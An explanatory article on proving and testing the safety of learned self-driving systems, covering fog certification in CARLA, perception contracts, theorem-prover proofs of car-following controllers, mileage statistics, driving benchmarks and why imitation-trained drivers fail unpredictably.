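The team first tried to produce the fog with a standard optical formula. The images looked reasonably like the simulator's fog, but the network reacted to them far more strongly, so the team dropped the formula. The team also gave up on rain, which the simulator draws with a random element that two fixed images cannot represent.

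### Steering in simulated fog

Ghalan and colleagues ran their September 2026 study in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each network steered a simulated Tesla Model 3 using a single front camera, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 mph (32 km/h). The car drove on a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter bends, but the networks did not have to handle the intersections.

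For each road, the team trained one network on clear weather alone and another on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The smallest network had 5,152 ReLUs and the largest had 101,888. Bound propagation takes more computation as networks grow, so the team first trained a larger "teacher" network and then trained these smaller ones to copy it.

The safety criterion starts from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle Δδ for T seconds, the car moves sideways by about

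v²T²Δδ / 2L

where v is its speed and L is its wheelbase, 3.005 metres. The team set T to 1.85 seconds. With that value, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 2.19 feet, so this is the tolerance.

The verifier then takes camera positions along the route, 133 of them on the arterial road. At each one, it uses CROWN to bound how far fog or darkness can move the steering from the network's own output in clear weather. The team certifies the network if the average deviation over the lap stays within the tolerance, whatever the strength of the disturbance at each position. Testing every combination of just ten strengths at the 133 positions would take 10¹³³ drives, whereas the calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. Splitting each range of strengths into pieces helped here too. The team used 16 pieces, because with only four, the bound in one case was 1.07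 times the tolerance.

The team also drove three simulated laps for each combination of network and condition, with the condition at full strength. The bracketed figures in the table are the furthest the centre of the car strayed from the centre of the lane.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane (1.32 ft); certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
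| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane (0.37 ft); certified | Stayed in lane (0.85 ft); certified | Stayed in lane (0.54 ft); certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane (1.95 ft); not certified | Stayed in lane (1.00 ft); not certified | Stayed in lane (2.19 ft); certified |

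All four networks also passed in clear weather, but those certificates are trivial because the method measures deviation from the clear image, which is zero by definition in clear weather.

The calculation agrees with the driving in ten of the twelve cases in the table. The two exceptions both involve the arterial network trained on all conditions, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but did not get a certificate. The team found that varying the condition's strength from one position to the next can raise the average error to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so loose bounds do not explain the missing certificates. When the fog has the same strength along the whole road, the average error stays within the tolerance at every strength. Real fog does drift in patches, but to cause the larger error it would have to thicken and thin in just the pattern that always pushes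 the steering the same way. The certificate therefore requires more than a lap does, and probably more than any real road would.

The arterial network trained only on clear weather has the same weakness as the toy network. Its average steering error is 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog but 1.01, just over the limit, at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, the error is 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. If the team had checked only the full-strength images, it would have certified the network for both conditions.

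The fog result is fragile, however. Ghalan and colleagues fitted the value of 1.85 seconds to the highway laps, based on the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane, and then used it unchanged on the arterial road. The tolerance depends on the square of this time, so reducing the time to about 1.84 seconds would bring 1.01 back within the limit. They report that the highway verdicts hold over a wide range of values, but they make no such claim for the arterial road.

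The paper's explanation for the failed laps also has a problem. It attributes them to the intermediate strengths, but the car left its lane in full-strength fog, where the average error was well within the tolerance, so the criterion evidently missed something there. One possible reason is that errors to the left and right cancel out in the average, even if one is large enough to take the car out of its lane. Another is that a car that has started to drift receives images from positions outside the verified set. The refusal to certify was correct, but perhaps for the wrong reason, and nobody has yet tested the car at the intermediate strengths to check.

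A network can also be certified when the car has no room to spare. In low sun, the arterial network trained on all conditions was certified even though the car used the full 2.19 feet available. The proof limits only the extra error caused by low sun, and with this network the car already strayed 1.30 feet in clear weather.

The proof assumes that a real camera in fog would record something close to one of the blends. This is doubtful even for ordinary thin fog, which leaves the nearby road fairly clear but still hides distant objects, whereas a blend reduces the haze by the same fraction at every distance. Similarly, a blend of day and night images looks like a double exposure, not dusk. The criterion also covers only the car's position in its lane, not other traffic, so a certified network could hold its lane in fog and still hit the woman who stepped off the kerb.

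### Proofs that assume a limit on perception errors

Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois and his colleagues take a different approach, suited to modular stacks. They leave the images aside and calculate how wrong the perception module can be before the car becomes unsafe. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a faulty speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 mph below the limit will never speed.

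In the example of the woman at the kerb, the car must brake when she is in its path and 24 metres away or less. If the perception module's distance estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres, the engineer can program the car to brake at any reading of 26 metres or less. When she is 24 metres away or less, the reading is at most 26, so the car brakes.

The general version is called a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that gives, for each true state x of the car and its surroundings, a set of readings M(x). Let R be a set of safe states in which the car should remain. The contract has to meet two conditions:

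- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environmental condition covered, the reading that the perception module produces lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R, if the controller acts on any reading in M(x), the next state is also in R.

If both hold, a car that starts in R stays there, however long it drives. Correctness involves only the controller and the car's motion, so engineers can prove it with established methods. Conformance depends on what the camera and the perception network do in fog, rain and glare. Miao and colleagues say researchers check it empirically, on recorded inputs and outputs. Mitra told Quanta Magazine that his team can give a "statistical guarantee" of whether a given network stays within the bounds. The data behind that guarantee therefore limit how strong the safety proof can be. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the same idea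 to aircraft that land using cameras.

Miao and colleagues also tested what happens when conformance fails. They simulated a car following another vehicle, using one existing vision network to detect that vehicle and another to find the lane. For each reading, their method estimated the set of true states that could have produced it and passed the riskiest one to the controller. The method made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the corrected trips took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the 12 that remained unsafe to violations of conformance, in which the true state could lie outside the estimated set. They had used another neural network to learn those sets from data, so the guarantee depended on that network too.

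### Proofs about positions and speeds

Proofs are also possible for a neural network that chooses when to accelerate and brake, provided it receives positions and speeds instead of images. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) presents such a proof for a car following another on a single highway lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with step-by-step decisions.

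They began with the physics and left the network out. The car behind must be able to stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible:

x + v²/2b + L < x′ + v′²/2B

Here x and v are the position and speed of the car behind, and b is the braking it can always rely on. The car in front has position x′, speed v′ and maximum braking B, and L is the length of a car. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with b at 5 metres per second squared and B at 8, the gap must be at least 34 metres, plus an allowance for reaction time. Prebet and colleagues proved that a car never hits the one in front if its controller brakes whenever its chosen acceleration would violate this condition. The proof holds for a trip of any length, even if the reaction time and braking force vary within set limits.

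They then checked whether a trained network with two layers of 256 ReLUs kept to the same limits. The network chose between braking, accelerating and holding the car's speed. The car never crashed in 1,000 ordinary simulations, according to Prebet and colleagues' presentation of the work. But the verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network chose an unsafe action. Running the ordinary simulator from those regions produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the team made the car in front brake hard, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Cars in the training simulator rarely braked hard, so the network had not learned to respond.

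The team trained a second, much smaller network with frequent emergency braking. It completed 1,000 runs behind a braking car without a crash, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Neither network was proven safe, even though both had clean test records. When a simple monitor replaced any action outside the proven limits, the first network had no crashes in either setting.

Networks of this kind can be proved safe in some cases. Teuber and colleagues used the same approach on a network that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight. They checked it separately for each of eight possible previous instructions to the pilot. For two of them, they proved that the network's advice was safe, leaving out "clear of conflict" advice. For the other six, the verifier found thousands of unsafe regions.

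All these results assume the positions and speeds are correct. If the perception module misses the car in front, x′ and v′ are wrong or absent, and the theorem no longer applies to the actual traffic.

### Connecting the proofs to a camera

In principle, these methods could be combined. A theorem prover would show that the controller is safe if the distance estimate is accurate to within 2 metres, and a verifier such as CROWN would show that the perception network is always that accurate. The second proof would again need a definition of the images.

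One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a network to supply that definition. Ladner and colleagues describe a generator network that produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, with four further inputs that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The two networks together have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so the verifier has far less to cover than if every pixel could vary. The images measure at most 64 by 64 pixels.

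The same technique could work for an end-to-end system. Another problem in the competition joins a generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, so the combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading and outputs a control command. A driving version would take the woman's distance and position and output the car's braking, so the pedestrian rule could apply to it directly. As with the rendering procedure Seshia and colleagues described, the proof would not cover camera images that the generator cannot produce.

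## How much testing would show that a learned driver is safe?

A proof covers only the conditions that someone can define exactly. For everything else, developers test the car by driving it and counting what goes wrong. This doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels, because people can see whether the car hit one. But serious crashes are so rare that a car far more dangerous than a human driver can still travel a long distance without having one.

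### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has a fixed probability λ of a fatal accident in each mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

The higher λ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without a death, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. After one million miles without a death, that limit is about three deaths per million miles. On American roads in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles, so the car could still be about 275 times as dangerous as the average human driver.

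To bring the limit down to the human rate, the car must drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the same figure and estimates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If one person died during the test, the 2.996 would become 4.74, and the cars would have to drive 435 million miles.

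Even a clean result would show only that the car is no worse than the average human driver. That average includes drunk drivers, and Kalra and Paddock note that drunkenness is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. A car that matched the average would probably be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

### Showing that the car is better

It takes much more driving to show an improvement. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the car's lower rate. The required distance is

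n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, n is about 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99. A shorter test could not reliably distinguish that improvement from chance. The required distance grows quickly as the gap between the two rates narrows, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

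Less serious events are more common and need fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Show the car is no worse, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
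| Show the car is better, if its rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, but it is uncertain because drivers do not report every crash. One study suggested that official figures miss 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries. The rate also changes over time. Deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to the much lower 2013 figure, partly because cars became safer.

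Kalra and Paddock were thinking of test fleets, but the largest fleets are now much bigger. If each of the 1.3 million vehicles that receive Tesla's self-driving software drove only 10 miles a day with it, they would cover 275 million miles in three weeks and 11.3 billion in less than two and a half years. Distance alone is no longer an obstacle for a company of that size. But nearly all of those cars have a human supervisor, so their record measures the safety of the software and the supervisor together.

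### What retraining does to old miles

The formulas also assume that λ stays the same during the test, but developers keep changing the software. In a modular stack, an engineer who edits one margin can show that the rest of the code is unchanged, so many earlier test results still apply. An end-to-end network retrained to leave pedestrians more room might also brake later for cyclists, and nobody can rule that out by comparing the old weights with the new ones.

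Strictly speaking, the old miles are evidence about a network that is no longer in the car. They still support a claim about the new network if it is at least as safe as the old one, but that is what the developer needs to show. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that verifying changes in performance statistically would take many millions of miles. If a company released a new network every three months, the hypothetical Tesla fleet would cover about 1.2 billion miles with each version. That is enough for the zero-death test but only a tenth of what it takes to show a 20% improvement. A test fleet of 100 cars would cover about 5.5 million miles per version, which is too few to draw any useful conclusion about deaths.

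### Replaying recorded drives

The quickest way to check a retrained network is an open-loop test on old recordings. The usual score is the average distance between the path the network plans and the path the human drove. But the recordings contain only situations that a human driver got into, so the test doesn't measure how well the network recovers from its own mistakes.

The score also counts any difference from the human driver as an error. When the woman steps off the kerb, a network that brakes half a second earlier than the recorded driver gets a similar penalty to one that brakes half a second later, although only the late one endangers her.

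In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed how little such a test can reveal. They trained a small network without camera images, using only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, its planned paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. UniAD and VAD, which received similar information as well as camera images, had average errors of 0.46 and 0.37 metres. The planned paths of all three hit another road user in 0.33% to 0.37% of cases.

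The small network did well because 73.9% of the recordings show a car driving straight ahead, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. Li and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. VAD lost all ability to detect objects, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images but told VAD that the car was moving at half its true speed, the error rose to 3.19 metres. Song and colleagues later found the same weakness in vision-language models, where a model without images scored as well as the others.

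The ranking changed when the team counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. The network without cameras now did worst, at 2.93%, compared with 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. The choice of score also matters for safety. UniAD's optional final step, which moves the planned path away from other road users, cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the road-edge crossing rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. The new measure has its own weakness, because a plan to stay still almost never crosses the road edge and so scores well even on a motorway.

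### Benchmarks that let the network make mistakes

Researchers have since built tests that depend less on copying one driver. Guan and colleagues list several, which differ in how much the network's output affects the test. NAVSIM uses real recordings to calculate what would happen over the next few seconds if the car followed its planned path. It can therefore penalise a collision or reward progress, but the other road users keep moving as they did in the recording, even if the car pulls out in front of them. WOD-E2E, from Waymo, concentrates on rare situations and uses human ratings of possible paths, so a safe alternative to the recorded path can score well, but the planned path still doesn't change the camera images that follow.

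Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test on short routes in the CARLA simulator. UniAD, which scored well on recorded drives, scores 45.8 there, while newer systems score above 80. But Bench2Drive tests networks on the same kinds of scenarios they trained on, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured this effect with 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one has an unfamiliar feature, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It tested seven learned systems three times each. The table gives results for UniAD and the four strongest systems. PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions from the simulator instead of sensor data.

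| System | Bench2Drive score | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% |

Across all seven systems, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The Bench2Drive ranking was also a poor predictor of performance on the changed routes. TransFuser++ did best on them despite having the lowest Bench2Drive score of the four stronger systems.

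Results varied widely around this average, depending on the situation. The four stronger systems lost 7.2% on a combined score when the change affected only the look of something the car had to slow down for, but 53.6% when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. SimLingo hit people in 87% of the runs in which a small group walked along its lane.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested a rule-based driver with exact knowledge of the scene. It succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, which shows that the routes can be driven safely. But the team had extended the rules to cover the new scenarios, so the result doesn't show that rules cope better with surprises.

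The team does not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads. The benchmark also covers very little driving. Its 200 routes average 219 metres, so a full run is about 44 kilometres. It can show that a network fails when people walk in its lane, but not how often a car will encounter that situation.

### Making rare events common

Developers can also use simulation to estimate the real crash rate, if they know how often each situation occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a pedestrian stepping into the road once every 10,000 miles. In 99% of these encounters the driver has plenty of time to react, and in 1% the driver has less than two seconds. A developer who simulated encounters at their natural frequency would use nearly all the computing time on easy ones.

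The developer can instead make half of the simulated encounters short ones and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. If p(x) is the real probability of encounter x and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, each crash counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

crash probability per encounter ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the crashes in N runs

Here each short encounter has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Suppose the car crashes in 50 of 10,000 runs, always in short encounters. The estimated crash rate is then 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or one crash per 10,000 encounters. With one encounter every 10,000 miles, that is one such crash per 100 million miles. To record 50 of these crashes on the road, the car would have to drive about 5 billion miles.

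This saving depends on three assumptions. First, the developer must know how often each kind of encounter really happens. If 2% of real encounters are short instead of 1%, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. Second, the simulated car must crash as often as the real one would in the same encounter. If real pedestrians are harder to see than simulated ones, and the car hits 3% of them in short encounters instead of 1%, the true rate is three times the estimate. More simulated runs would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Third, the list of situations must be complete, because the estimate leaves out crashes in any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

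Developers can check the first two assumptions against real driving, at least for common encounters. They have little real driving data on the rarest ones, which is why they needed the simulation.

### Four autopilots in critical situations

Testers can also choose difficult situations to find out whether the car fails when it could have avoided failing, rather than to estimate a rate. Many driving scores don't separate these two aims. The CARLA Leaderboard, for example, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit and by 0.7 for each red light run. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian gets 50 points, while one that finishes after running three red lights and hits nobody gets 34.

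*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) also criticises the Leaderboard for including situations in which a crash may be unavoidable. In five of the Leaderboard's ten types of difficult situation, another road user breaks the rules or something else abnormal happens. The paper's own method, CCTest, uses only situations in which the car has a safe option.

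At a junction with a yield sign, for instance, the tested car has to give way to a car approaching at the speed limit, v. If the tested car needs T seconds to clear the crossing, it can go first only if the other car is at least vT away. Otherwise it has to wait, and CCTest always gives it enough room to stop. CCTest places the other car at distances close to vT, where the right decision changes from waiting to going, because wrong decisions are most likely there.

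The team tested InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, and found crashes, traffic violations, unintended route changes or departures from the road in the tests of these systems. The results for InterFuser, which has a rule-based component that adjusts its speed, show how sharply behaviour can change with distance:

- **Yield sign, starting from rest, other car 5, 10 or 15 metres from the crossing.** InterFuser broke the rules in all 225 runs. In 210 of them it was in the crossing at the same time as the other car, and in the other 15 it stopped in the other car's way.
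- **Yield sign, starting from rest, other car 30, 35 or 40 metres away.** It crossed safely in all 210 runs in which the exit was clear.
- **Merging at 4 metres per second, other car 7.5 metres from the merge point.** With at least 40 metres of clear road ahead, InterFuser pulled out in 64 of 65 runs, and the other car ran into it each time.

Some tests gave different results when the team repeated them. In one merge from rest, five runs with identical starting positions ended in two safe merges, one safe wait and two crashes. The simulator contributed to this variation because it can produce slightly different sensor data for the same scene. In other cases, InterFuser merged safely in all five runs with a short gap ahead, but crashed in one of five when the gap was longer and the merge should have been easier. Even five clean runs are weak evidence because, by the same reasoning as for clean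 miles, they are compatible with a crash probability of up to 45%.

The team picked these situations for their difficulty, so the fractions are not crash rates. The four autopilots are also research systems with top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h, so the results are weak evidence of how a commercial car would perform. They do show that a test result at one distance may not hold a few metres further on, and proofs are meant to cover such untested cases.

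### What real fleets have shown

Waymo's driving record is the best evidence against the claim that nobody can show a learned driver to be safe. The company began as Google's self-driving project, whose cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Kalra and Paddock cite a study that found this was too little driving to compare the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have since driven well over 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In Waymo's published comparisons, they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

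A fleet of that size can confirm large improvements in common outcomes, which take far fewer miles to confirm than the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example. Suppose the fleet drives 100 million miles and causes 20 reported injuries, while human drivers would cause 77 over the same distance in the same places. Such a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the fleet's injury rate would run from about 16% to 40% of the human rate.

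The same 100 million miles would be much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers would cause about one death over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would leave an upper limit of three, nearly three times the human rate. The result would also apply only to the operational design domain in which the fleet drove, so a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of safety in snow. Waymo's record reflects the whole vehicle, including its onboard checks, and not the learned driver alone.

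Tesla's claims are harder to assess. Musk and other executives have said that Full Self-Driving is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), researchers object that Tesla counts only crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars, then compares them with a US rate that includes much milder crashes. If one crash in five set off an airbag, this comparison would make Tesla's cars look five times safer than equally safe drivers. Tesla also compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features, so part of any difference would remain even if people drove the Teslas themselves.

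In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying crash data. They called the company's analysis "weak and misleading". Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that a Tesla manager also told Swedish regulators the software could save 32,000 lives. The figure is based on replacing every vehicle in the United States with a Tesla using the software.

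These objections show that the published comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of crash severity and vehicle age, not that the software is dangerous. A fair comparison would count the same kinds of crash in both groups, on similar roads and in cars of similar age, though it would still measure the software and the supervising driver together.

Even a fair comparison based on a very large fleet gives an average, which can hide a dangerous weakness in one rare situation. Suppose that once every 10 million miles, a pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped bus at night in heavy rain. A fleet that drives 100 million miles meets this situation about ten times. If it hits no one in those ten encounters, the probability of a crash in that situation could still be as high as 26%. A fleet that did hit the pedestrian 26% of the time would have only 2.6 extra crashes per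 100 million miles, compared with 190 reported crashes for human drivers, so its overall record could look excellent.

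## Why are a learned driver's failures hard to predict?

Developers usually learn of a weakness in a driving network only after the car has failed. If they knew beforehand that the network mishandled pedestrians behind stopped buses, they could simulate a thousand such scenes, retrain it and test it again. But a network trained by imitation can match human drivers in nearly every recorded scene and still fail in a slightly different one, for reasons that nobody would guess from its test results.

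### Small errors that grow

Suppose a learned driver makes ten decisions per second and, on recorded drives, chooses a wrong action with probability ε = 0.0001 at each step. One minute contains T = 600 steps, so a developer might expect εT = 0.06 wrong actions per minute, or about one every 17 minutes.

That estimate holds only without distribution shift. One wrong action can take the car outside the recorded situations, where nobody has measured the network's error rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the bad case, in which the network gets completely lost after its first mistake. If every later action is also wrong, a mistake at the first step costs 600 wrong actions, one at the second step costs 599, and so on. The expected number per minute is then about

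ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2 = 18

A general limit of this kind appears in the work of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, who credit it to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

Here J(π) is the expected total cost when the network drives for T steps, J(π*) is the expert's cost, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the example, the network's mistakes can raise the total cost of a one-minute drive by as much as 36. Over a drive twice as long, the increase could be four times as large.

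Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a network on an expert's driving. They then let the network drive, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the process. The new limit is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεT + a constant

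where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the constant left out, the extra cost falls from 36 to 0.06. Both figures are worst-case limits, not forecasts, and a car that drifts slightly and steers back will do far better than the first one.

The improvement also depends on several assumptions. In the second formula, ε is the error rate in situations the network creates, which may be higher than the rate on recorded drives. The proof requires a bowl-shaped training loss, which deep networks don't have. And u is small only if the expert can undo the mistake. If the car has already swerved in front of a lorry, u could be as large as the cost of the whole remaining drive, which would eliminate the improvement.

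In a racing game with a track floating in space, Ross and colleagues found that training on more laps by a human player did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were too similar for the system to learn how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of new data.

Later theory shows that errors can grow more slowly or much faster than T². According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and training uses a particular loss function, the guaranteed limit on error does not depend on the length of the drive. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the errors of simple networks can grow exponentially unless the expert's data are sufficiently spread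 out. A developer cannot tell from a low error rate on recordings which of these results applies to a particular car.

Recent end-to-end systems still have this problem. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) studied SimLingo, the camera-based system that hit groups of pedestrians in Fail2Drive. Collisions caused about 80% of SimLingo's failures on Bench2Drive. When it drove in the simulator, its time to collision (the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed) was often much shorter than in its training data. So it kept getting into near-crashes that its training had hardly covered.

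Researchers let SimLingo drive, had a rule-based expert take over around its failures, and retrained it on about 51,000 new samples mixed with old ones. Its success rate rose from 67% to 74% on Bench2Drive and from 55% to 66% on Fail2Drive's changed routes. On routes about ten times as long, its driving score rose from 22 to 44. This method requires letting the car get into danger, which is why the researchers used simulation.

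### Copying the driver for the wrong reason

A network can also match a human driver's actions by relying on something that did not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose the driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds and the camera records 30 frames in that time. The light is off in the first frame and on in the other 29. A network that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 29 of the 30 frames without using the pedestrian.

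On the road, the network brakes only when the dashboard's brake light is on, which can't happen until the network brakes. If the developers cover the dashboard during training, the network has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, so it drives better despite having less information.

Real systems receive similar clues from the car's recent speeds and positions. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, which compared two otherwise identical networks:

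| Network | Error on recorded driving | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's recent path | 0.83 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.99 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information did better on the recordings but worse on the road. The margins of error are wide, especially for collisions, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in a controlled test with the game Pong. When they added a symbol for the previous move to each image, the network's error on recordings fell, but it scored lower in the game. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

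A test on recorded drives can't expose the mistake, because the misleading clue predicts the expert's actions just as well in those recordings. Developers can reveal it by changing the clue independently, for example by switching the brake light on by hand and asking the expert whether to brake. They can also let the network drive. But a camera image may contain hundreds of possible clues, and developers may not know which one to change.

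In one such failure, a car stops and doesn't start again. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) documents this in the CARLA simulator. A car waiting at a red light stays still in almost every recorded frame, so the network learns that a car at zero speed should not accelerate. The car can then stay stopped after the light turns green, because its speed is still zero.

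The team trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and those trained on more data ended a larger share of test drives with the car stuck. In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours did best overall. All the data came from one simulated town, so the extra hours mostly repeated common situations.

The team reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual clues such as traffic lights, but some cars still failed to restart. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

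Codevilla and colleagues also trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They report that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Starting from weights trained on ordinary photographs reduced this figure only to 38%. One network often ran into the cars ahead. Another had fewer crashes but tended to stop when there was no danger, and ran out of time. So even a developer who knows how one network fails can't assume that a retrained copy will fail in the same way.

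### Unfamiliar versions of familiar scenes

Drivers often meet rare situations because there are so many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once in 10 million miles. It will meet a rare situation every 1,000 miles on average, but a million miles of recorded driving will contain only about a tenth of the kinds. Engineers call this the long tail. It matters more because networks don't reliably apply what they have learned to new situations, and people can't tell in advance which ones will cause trouble.

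The Fail2Drive benchmark, on which the success of seven learned drivers fell by an average of 22.8%, shows how hard their failures are to predict. Gerstenecker and colleagues changed the roadworks in their simulated scenes. When they removed the main warning sign, the combined score of TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0 instead failed when they removed the cones but left the large sign. Its score fell from 100 to 0, even though it was given exact object positions. A developer who had tested only TransFuser++ would have guessed wrong about PlanT 2.0.

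The networks also reacted to objects that did not matter. PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because cones stand in similar places in its training data. When the people crossing the road were replaced with animals, two of the systems were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles.

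In the most extreme test, a wall blocked the whole road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest systems' scores fell from about 100 to 0. TransFuser++ hit the wall too, although it uses lidar, which measures the distance to a solid surface whatever is printed on it. Such a wall is unlikely on a real street, but the test shows that a learned driver may not brake for an obstacle even when its sensors can detect it.

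### Small changes to the image

A slight change in appearance can cause some failures. Researchers have altered small parts of real road signs so that image-recognition networks, including one in a production car's driver-assistance system, classified them as different signs, though people still read them correctly. These experiments mostly tested sign recognition, not complete end-to-end drivers, so they show that the weakness exists in the real world but not how often it would cause a crash.

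A network can be this sensitive because it adds up so many inputs. Suppose each of the 39,600 brightness values in a small camera image changes a little, and each change moves a sum inside the network by 0.00004. The sum typically moves by about 0.008 if the changes go in random directions, because they mostly cancel, but by about 1.6, or 200 times as much, if they all push it the same way. Testers who add random noise to images will therefore almost never find the changes that matter most.

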